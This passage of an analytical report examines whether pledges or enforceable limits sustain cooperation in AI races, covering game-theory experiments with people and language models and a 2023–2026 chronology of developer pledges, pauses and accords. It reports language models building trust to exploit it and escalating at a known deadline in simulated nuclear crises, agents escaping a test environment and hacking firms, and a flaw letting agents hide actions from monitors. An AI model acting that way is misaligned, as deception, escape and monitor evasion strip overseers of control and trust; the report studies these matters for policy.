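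The result changes when players can respond almost immediately. Friedman and Oprea let people switch between cooperation and defection at any moment and found far more cooperation than in their eight-round games. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) then compared known and random endings under similar conditions. People cooperated more when they knew when the game would end, and with experience they defected later rather than earlier. A known deadline therefore threatens cooperation less if a defector has only moments to profit before the other side reacts. AI developers could not react nearly that quickly if they learn of a rival's training run months after it starts.

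### Talk without penalties

Players in the experiments described so far could not talk to each other or make agreements. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) compared talk alone, penalties alone, and both together in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later summarised the group's findings in a handbook chapter, *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002).

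Eight people share a resource such as a fishery. In each round, each person has 25 tokens to divide between the shared resource and a safe investment with a fixed return. The more tokens the group puts into the resource, the less each token there earns. The group earns most if it puts 36 tokens in total into the resource, but in equilibrium selfish players put in 64 and get 39% of the maximum gain. Repetition should not help, as in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma.

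| What the players could do | Gain as a share of the maximum | After subtracting fees and fines | Decisions that broke the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punish | 21% | – | – |
| Talk once | 55% | – | 25% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | – | 13% |
| Punish without talking | 37% | 9% | – |
| Talk once, with punishment imposed on the group | 85% | 67% | – |
| Talk, then vote to allow punishment | 93% | 90% | 4% |

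The players met face to face and agreed on how many tokens each would invest, but they then chose in private, and nobody enforced the agreement. This was only a pledge, in the sense used for developers, but it still more than doubled their gains.

Talking might have helped partly because it let people work out the best plan together. To check this, another researcher told a group the best plan, and it made no difference beyond the next round. Ostrom concludes that talk helps mainly because people make promises, see that most others keep them, and can criticise the group when somebody doesn't.

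Pledges worked less well when people had more to gain by breaking them. Groups that talked before every round reached 99% of the maximum when each person had 10 tokens, but only 73% when each had 25. Ostrom compares this to farmers who share a forest and have either handsaws or chainsaws. The comparison suggests that a pledge between AI developers would work less well if each developer could do more in a single round.

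These figures are averages over many rounds, so broken promises in the last one might not show. Experiments with a single round avoid this problem, because the first round is also the last. In 2006 the economists Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg studied a game in which one person decides whether to trust another, who can then profit by betraying that trust. People who could first send a message to their partner behaved more honestly than people who couldn't, especially if they had made a promise. Charness and Dufwenberg suggested that people feel guilty about disappointing expectations they have raised. Some people therefore keep promises even when there are no later rounds, but many in the experiment broke theirs or never made one.

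The psychologist Daniel Balliet pooled the results of many such experiments in 2010 and found that communication has a large positive effect on cooperation in social dilemmas. The effect was much stronger for face-to-face conversations than for written messages. Developers usually publish their pledges as texts, so the weaker effect of written messages is probably more relevant to them.

### Penalties that players impose on each other

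In the experiments by Ostrom and her colleagues, a player could punish another by paying a fee to fine them. The experimenters subtracted the money, so the fined player could not refuse to pay. This makes the fine an enforceable penalty, even though the players decided when to use it and there was no regulator.

When players could not talk to each other, fining did more harm than good. Players fined each other much more than the theory predicts, and some fined people they suspected of having fined them. The group managed its resource better, but the fees and fines exceeded the gains from doing so, leaving the group with 9% of the maximum gain instead of the 21% it earned without fining.

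Punishment was far more useful when combined with talk, and it worked best when groups chose it themselves. Those groups broke only 4% of their agreements and rarely needed to spend much on fines. But some of this success may be because groups that vote for fines are already more determined to cooperate than groups that refuse them.

Penalties do not increase cooperation in every experiment. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports on a similar shared resource in which punishment by other players failed to increase cooperation, whether or not the players could talk. Informal agreements were significantly more effective than punishment. The paper notes that earlier successes with punishment mostly came from games with simpler payoffs.

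In the best-known of these successes, in 2000, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had groups of four decide how much to contribute to a common project in each of ten rounds. Without punishment, contributions fell to a low level by the end. When players could pay to reduce each other's earnings and the groups stayed together, contributions rose over time and remained high in the tenth and final round.

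A purely selfish player would not pay to punish anyone after the tenth round, because no later behaviour remains to be influenced. If everyone knew that all the others were selfish, the threat of punishment would deter no one. The threat works because enough people are angry enough to punish anyway. It is doubtful that companies would do the same, because a board would have to justify spending money on revenge. A penalty imposed by a regulator or a contract can be credible without anger, provided that it still applies once the race is over.

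### Commitments that players cannot withdraw

Binding offers are a more direct way to change the payoffs. In 1999 James Andreoni and Hal Varian let players in a prisoner's dilemma offer to pay each other for cooperating, and the experimenters enforced the offers. Players could pay only for cooperation. This rule excluded the manipulative offers that cause problems in Jackson and Wilkie's model. In theory, every player should have offered just enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other, and then cooperated. Cooperation rose substantially but was far from universal. Some players offered too little, and others defected even when cooperating would have paid them more.

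The offers applied to each round separately, so the last round was no different from the others. This is an important advantage over agreements that depend on future retaliation. But the result shows that a binding mechanism that works in theory can still fail when people set its terms badly.

People can also commit themselves to a long relationship without committing to cooperate in it. Embrey and colleagues describe an experiment by Frédéric Schneider and Roberto Weber in which players chose how many rounds to play together. Players cooperated more in long relationships they had chosen than in equally long ones the experimenters had imposed. Those who cooperated conditionally were more willing to sign up for many rounds, so the choice gave players information about their partners. Similarly, a developer that expected to defect soon would have less reason to agree to a ten-year programme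 of joint inspections.

Openness about past behaviour can have a similar effect. In a repeated game where one player moved before the other, Caleb Cox and colleagues showed first movers how their partners had behaved in an earlier game, and cooperation increased. If cooperation depended only on doubt about the partner's character, as in the theory from Kreps and colleagues, removing that doubt should have reduced it.

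### From students to firms

The New York students earned between $12 and $35, and the people who played for a month earned $107 on average. Nobody knows how they would have behaved if defection had been worth billions of dollars. The effect of relative payoffs is clearer, because in several of these experiments people cooperated less when they could gain more by defecting.

Companies also decide as groups, and groups seem to be more calculating. Embrey and colleagues cite an experiment by John Kagel and Peter McGee in which pairs of people discussed and chose each move together. These teams defected earlier than individuals, and their cooperation unravelled faster, although some of it survived. Their recorded discussions show that they tried to defect one round before their opponents but didn't consider that their opponents might be doing the same. A company with strategists and lawyers might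 consider that.

The comparison favours cooperation in another respect. The students learned to defect sooner by playing the same game dozens of times, whereas developers will run the race to advanced AI only once. The most relevant data may therefore come from each subject's first game. In the eight- and ten-round games that Embrey and colleagues analysed, beginners cooperated between 17% and 52% of the time overall, and between 14% and 37% of them cooperated even in the last round. They were also less predictable than experienced players, which can both help and hurt cooperation.

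Developers are also much less certain of their payoffs than the subjects were. When Bereby-Meyer and Roth made the payoffs in their experiment partly random, people were slower to learn both to cooperate in early rounds and to defect in late ones.

The finding about steady cooperators may be the hardest to apply to AI developers. These players earned less than everyone else for a month, but they could keep playing, and no investor could replace them. A company that accepts lower profits on principle may lose its staff, funding or independence. The number of leading developers is also small, so a minority of 40% would be two companies out of five, and a change of management at one of them could halve it.

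Every round in these experiments had the same payoffs, and a player who lost the last one earned only slightly less money. Developers fear a last round that could be worth more than all the earlier ones together, and none of these experiments tested whether promises hold in such a round.

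## Experiments framed as an AI race, with people and language models

Some newer experiments put players in a technology race, where the leader gets a large prize and going faster increases the danger. The players are people in some of these experiments and language models in others.

### A technology race between volunteers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing one rival for technological supremacy. (The instructions did not mention AI.) In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They also earned points in every round:

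| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets 0.6, B gets 2.4 |
| **A is unsafe** | A gets 2.4, B gets 0.6 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

The company with the most steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and companies that tied shared the prize. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the company's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that had been unsafe in six rounds out of nine faced a 40% risk. The loser faced no risk, and a setback never harmed the rival, so this game leaves out the shared disaster that many models of AI races include.

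| Maximum risk | Average points each if both are always safe | Average points each if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices after round one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

When the maximum risk was 90%, people still chose unsafe development more than half the time, even though two companies that were always unsafe would lose most of what they could have earned. The data did not support the researchers' prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, or their prediction that choices would depend on people's general attitude to risk, which an earlier task with gambles had measured.

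People took more risks when the maximum was 10%, but this comparison is weaker. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for nationality and other characteristics.

### Responding to the rival and falling behind

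The researchers then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that people's odds of making an unsafe choice were roughly twice as high if their rival had been unsafe in the previous round. Cooperation in repeated games relies on this kind of retaliation, but here it also spread unsafe behaviour from one company to the other.

The evidence is weaker for the effect in the study's title, that players who are behind take more risks. After a round in which both companies had been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead. If position made no difference, chance alone would produce an effect this large about 5% of the time, or 11% if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. When the player had been unsafe in the previous round, the estimates suggest that being ahead slightly raised the odds of another unsafe choice.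 Unsafe choices also put a company ahead, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

### Why a random ending makes this a different test

Every race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so the average was nine rounds. From round five on, there was an 80% chance that the rival would have another round in which to respond, well above the 50% needed to sustain cooperation in the standard example. The results therefore can't show what people would do when they know their rival can't retaliate.

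A known ending would have created a sharper conflict. Suppose both players know that the race lasts exactly nine rounds, the maximum risk is 60%, and both have been safe for eight rounds. Their choices in round nine then decide the whole race. These are their average total points:

| | B is safe in round nine | B is unsafe in round nine |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe in round nine** | A gets 59, B gets 59 | A gets 8.6, B gets 103 |
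| **A is unsafe in round nine** | A gets 103, B gets 8.6 | A gets 56, B gets 56 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with a temptation of 44 points. A single unsafe choice wins the race against a safe rival and carries a less than 7% risk of a setback. In the actual experiment, if a player had tried this in round nine, the rival might have had a tenth round to catch up.

### Language models in the same race

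Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same race with seven language models, each playing against itself. Five were lighter versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 models, and two were Anthropic's Claude models. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models.

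The models also differed in how they responded to the maximum risk. The table gives the share of unsafe choices for the five lighter models:

| Model | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

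Claude Opus 5's behavior changed most sharply with the maximum risk. It almost always acted unsafely at 10% and almost never at 90%. Two players who could coordinate perfectly would do much the same, because acting unsafely together earns slightly more than acting safely together at 10% and far less at 90%.

People varied much more than any single model. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. People played all eleven, whereas 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three, all mostly safe. A model can also match the human average while basing its choices on different things. GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as people's, but when Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each choice from the state of the race, the rival's previous move carried only 7% of the weight for that model, compared with 48% for people. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest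 to people in this respect, at 51%. A threat to retaliate would have little effect on a player whose choices don't depend on its rival's moves.

### More than two companies

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's unsafe rate rose or fell steadily as the number of companies grew.

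These races can't isolate the effect of extra competitors, because adding companies also changed the payoffs. Companies divide a fixed benefit in each round, and each company that develops safely loses a fixed number of points. If everyone is safe, each company earns 0.33 points a round with three companies, earns nothing with four, and loses 0.2 points with five. Each combination of model, risk level and number of companies also had only ten races.

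Being behind had no consistent effect either. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe at least 84% of the time in every position.

### Announced intentions in simulated nuclear crises

The players in these races could not make promises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash could make something closer to a pledge. They played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In every turn, each model publicly announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

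The models' actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time for Gemini. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low stakes, but once a crisis reached the nuclear level, it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of cases. Payne concludes from Claude's written reasoning that it was deliberately building trust to exploit later. Whatever the cause, a rival that judged Claude by its early record would have trusted it too much when a broken promise mattered most.

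Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline that the players knew about, and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in those. On a scale where 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its typical peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. It won none of its four games against other models without a deadline, but six of eight with one. In one game, it was mostly restrained for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign in the last turn, when Gemini expected it to use only conventional forces. (A random accident built into the simulation then turned the campaign into all-out war.)

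The deadline may not have caused this change, even though it resembles the last-round problem, because the games with deadlines also involved different crises. The players were also fighting over territory or survival and could not make binding agreements. The games therefore show that announcements can become unreliable as the stakes rise, but not whether enforcement would have helped.

### Messages and contracts in one-round games

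In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of commitment. They gave language models 1,535 short stories, each containing a one-round game. Of these, 490 were based on the prisoner's dilemma, including one in which two AI companies must each decide whether to delay a release to finish safety work. Across 15 models, both sides cooperated in 47% of the prisoner's dilemma stories, but the rate was 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus and 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

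Cobben and colleagues then added a few sentences to the stories and tested six models again:

| Addition to the story | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Message | The other side says it intends to cooperate |
| Contract | A contract with penalties binds the other side to cooperate |
| Penalties | A contract penalises either side for not cooperating |
| Payment | The other side offers to pay the model for cooperating |
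| Mediator | A respected mediator advises the model to cooperate |

With nothing added to the games, the models reached the best joint outcome 62% of the time across all six types. The contract raised this rate by only 3 percentage points and the mediator raised it by 31, with the other additions in between.

Theory would predict the contract's weak effect in a prisoner's dilemma, because the contract binds only the other side and leaves the temptation to defect in place. In the game of chicken, where each driver wants the other to swerve, such a contract can do harm. When Cobben and colleagues told the models that the other driver had promised to swerve, crashes rose from 6% to 26%. When they described the promise as a binding contract, crashes rose to 38%. Each side had read that the other was bound to swerve, so both drove straight. In each crash both sides broke the contract, which was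 possible only because the story described it but nobody enforced it.

The mediator's success is harder to explain by incentives, because advice doesn't change the payoffs. The models may simply have followed a respected expert's recommendation, which a company under commercial pressure might ignore.

For AI developers, the most relevant comparison is between the message, which resembles a pledge, and the penalties, which resemble an enforceable restriction on both sides. But the two additions differ in more than enforcement, because the message is about the other side's plans, while the penalties are about what will happen if the model itself defects. The story also doesn't give the size of the penalties, so a reader can't calculate whether they outweigh the gain from defecting.

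### Contracts that change the payoffs

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let language models agree on contracts that changed their scores. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the cooperator gets none. If a contract requires a lone defector to give the other player 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 point and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

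Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in four games of this general kind. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, all the models defected throughout. Contracts worked best, along with mediators that could choose moves for players who delegated their decisions. Repeating the game was less reliable, because cooperation fell sharply when the models faced a variety of partners. The models mostly justified their choices by self-interest, and cooperation became more common in simulations where higher-earning strategies spread. This suggests that the contracts worked by changing incentives rather than by relying on the models to be unusually kind.

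Earlier studies tested such mechanisms only one at a time, and some of those studies used agents that learn by trial and error. *CoopEval* compares four mechanisms, but it doesn't include a non-binding pledge, and its repeated games end at random.

### How much the wording matters

How language models behave in these games can depend heavily on how researchers present the games. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from their prisoner's dilemmas and showed only the payoffs, Claude 4.5 Opus went from cooperating in 98% of them to none. All the other models tested this way also cooperated less. In the race run by Pham and colleagues, an instruction describing the company's executive as either very cautious or very fond of risk changed the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

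Models may also misunderstand the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside their main comparison of seven. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. A stronger model would probably do better, but a model that makes legal moves may still not understand their consequences.

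Language models' familiarity with game theory is another problem. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified the type of game in about 97% of the cases that Cobben and colleagues gave them. A model that recognises a prisoner's dilemma may repeat the textbook answer, whereas a company's directors would have to work out what situation they were in. Models also have nothing of their own to lose in these games, and the human players in the technology race were competing for a prize of only £2.

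### The comparison these experiments leave out

None of these five studies compares a pledge with an enforceable restriction in an AI race that has a known last round. The technology race has no commitments and ends at random. The nuclear crises include announcements and deadlines but no enforcement, while the tests of contracts use single rounds or random endings.

Researchers could make the comparison with a small change to the technology race. They could tell every pair that the race lasts exactly nine rounds, let some pairs announce that they will stay safe, and let others sign an agreement that fines any unsafe choice. With a maximum risk of 60%, a fine of 48 points, or 96 pence, would make safety the better choice in round nine for companies that had been safe until then, whatever the rival did. Researchers would then check whether the pairs that had only announced their intentions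 also chose safety in round nine.

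## What happened when developers announced limits

AI developers have been announcing limits on their own work since 2023, so there is some evidence of how rivals respond. Nearly all of these limits are pledges, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company was keeping them.

### Pledges and safety frameworks, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would, among other things, test their models for dangerous abilities before release and protect them from theft. They did not promise to develop AI more slowly. More companies joined later, including Apple in July 2024 (White House 2024). In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on their publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was 53% overall and only 17% for protecting model weights, the numbers that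 make up a trained model. A company with excellent but secret security would have scored badly, but a rival trying to check whether the others were keeping their word would have had much the same information.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework, set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting deployment and development among the features such frameworks share. Anthropic had published the first framework in September 2023, and other leading companies followed, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Rivals did match this pledge, but each company could write and revise its own terms.

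Anthropic and OpenAI also wrote down when they might relax their limits, and over time these clauses came to depend more on what rivals did:

| Date | Framework | When the company may relax its limits |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, first version | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, second version | If another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
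| April 2025 | OpenAI, revised version | If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, third version | No duty to pause remains, only a promise to delay if Anthropic leads the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant |

The 2024 and 2025 clauses had conditions. To invoke its clause, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. OpenAI would have to announce its adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the danger.

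A release clause can strengthen an agreement, as in the earlier bond example, where a neutral holder decided whether a breach had occurred. Under these frameworks, however, the company that wants to relax its limit also judges whether its rival's safeguards are good enough.

Anthropic also loosened one promise without citing competition. Its 2023 framework sorted models into safety levels, and the company promised to define the fourth level, including the warning signs to test for, by the time its models reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, its framework had broad thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed tests. Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 text was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Outsiders could check this promise because Anthropic publishes old versions of its framework,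 but no one could penalise the company for dropping it.

According to Savine's chronology in *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*, the largest change came on 24 February 2026. Until then, Firstpost explains, Anthropic had to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's safety controls. The third version of its policy removed this requirement. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

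Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* reports that Anthropic replaced the duty with a promise to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. If every company promises only to match the others, they can all keep their word while making no effort, which is the problem Kalai and colleagues found with announcements of this kind. The promise to delay applies only while Anthropic considers itself the leader, so if every developer adopted it, it would normally bind at most one of them at a time.

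### From Davos to the employee petition

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Hassabis spoke in favour of a pause if their competitors paused too, but their remarks didn't commit either company to anything. About a month later, Anthropic dropped its duty to pause.

Anthropic did hold back a product that spring. On 7 April it revealed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic kept models of this class from the public partly because it considered them too dangerous to release (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders could see that Mythos was not on sale, but not how Anthropic used it internally. In October Amodei wrote that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", which, if true, means that rivals kept advancing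 during the delay.

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported. It offered to slow down only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse. Five days after the call, Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model more capable than any it had previously made generally available. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before the call.

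The employees' petition in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified capability level. The petition set no such level and bound no company. Altman welcomed it, saying that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow down.

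### Pauses that rivals learned about afterwards

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including the AI startup Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards. OpenAI had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

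The pause covered models intended for deployment, and OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold afterwards, but no outsider could confirm which runs had stopped. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the new security rules delayed research, and monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

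Anthropic had also stopped some work, but the public learned of it only on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that it had also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. The company paused this work because its models had taken unauthorised actions in incidents disclosed in late July.

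The two companies may therefore have slowed down during some of the same weeks without either knowing that the other had. In the models by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm can gain by stopping first because its rival will notice and stop too. A company that reveals its pause only after it ends can't prompt its rival to stop during the pause.

On 11 September, news came out that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) linked the idea to employee resignations, warnings from former researchers and the escapes by AI agents. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

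The next day, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He committed Anthropic to one step immediately, whatever its rivals did. It would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on standards and limits, and governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He wrote that companies should start setting standards voluntarily because laws take time (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

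Altman replied that OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk also endorsed the essay but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Hassabis expressed support too. The US and Chinese governments were less receptive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese development.

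Within days, OpenAI had matched Anthropic's promise about access. Anthropic had not yet made a promise about speed that OpenAI could match.

The companies have given outside evaluators less access than they promised. Zvi, the blogger who reprinted the July petition, reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they let evaluators in but withheld full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Outside reviewers have still learned a good deal. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. But Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow this down from the public report. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it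 had fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards in regular use, but the reviewers had not verified this.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that relied on this announcement would have learned of the restart three weeks late.

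During the pause, OpenAI also halted the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model and published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that each model must now pass before moving from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's own staff conduct these reviews, and a board committee oversees them. The company complained that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

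### The White House Accord

Six companies signed a common document while OpenAI's training was still on hold. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is one page long, and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Each company agreed to set up four layers of control:

| Layer | Its task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent unintended hacking |
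| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems |
| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the safeguards work |
| Board committee | Receive the reports and oversee the response |

The Accord contains no limit on speed or capability. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and NDTV Profit (2026) points out that it includes no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. A company could therefore comply fully while developing AI as fast as before, and could also appoint a lenient auditor. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law, according to the text.

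The leaders of Microsoft, Amazon and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but gave no details of its powers. Amodei called the Accord only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the Accord as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. On the same day, without breaking any term of the Accord, OpenAI launched a range of products that let AI act more independently, including a personal assistant.

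### A common limit needs a common measure

Developers that want to agree on a limit have to decide what to measure. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers usually report its logarithm, which is the average of

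−log p

over many tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower number means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and a score of 0.76 to 47%.

OpenAI's Pachocki wanted developers to commit to common limits, based on a model's perplexity, that they would not cross until they had better ways to monitor AI. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on this metric and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a newer model began to solve open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been giving its models, and the company expects further major abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki thought AI could help bring fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, according to *OpenAI scientist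 proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief said different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. Pachocki also acknowledged this problem, which arises because developers use different training data and test texts. OpenAI's test text comes from its own private code, so outsiders can't reproduce the figures.

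Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November and added that developers should limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that their essay does not settle who would verify the limits or what would happen to a developer that broke them. A common limit remains a set of pledges until both questions are answered.

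Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the equivalent figures for its Claude models and welcomed OpenAI's openness, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable. Perplexity reflects pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning can then make the model far more capable without changing the score. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability:

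| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Across three successive versions, Claude Sonnet likewise rose from 130 to 140 on the index with almost no change in pretraining loss (log-perplexity). Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the score, and that a limit on pretraining might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase rewards in unintended ways.

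He preferred a combination of capability tests, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, embedded auditors, and a waiting period before developers use a new model to build its successor. These measures address the danger more directly, but it is easier to dispute whether a developer has crossed a line. Perplexity fully meets Schelling's test that both sides can observe it only if developers agree on a shared text and let somebody else run the measurement.

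The choice of measure also affects rivals differently. A perplexity limit would first bind the developer furthest ahead in pretraining, while a rival that relied more on reinforcement learning could continue development. Each company has so far argued for measures it already uses.

### A delay that outsiders cannot date

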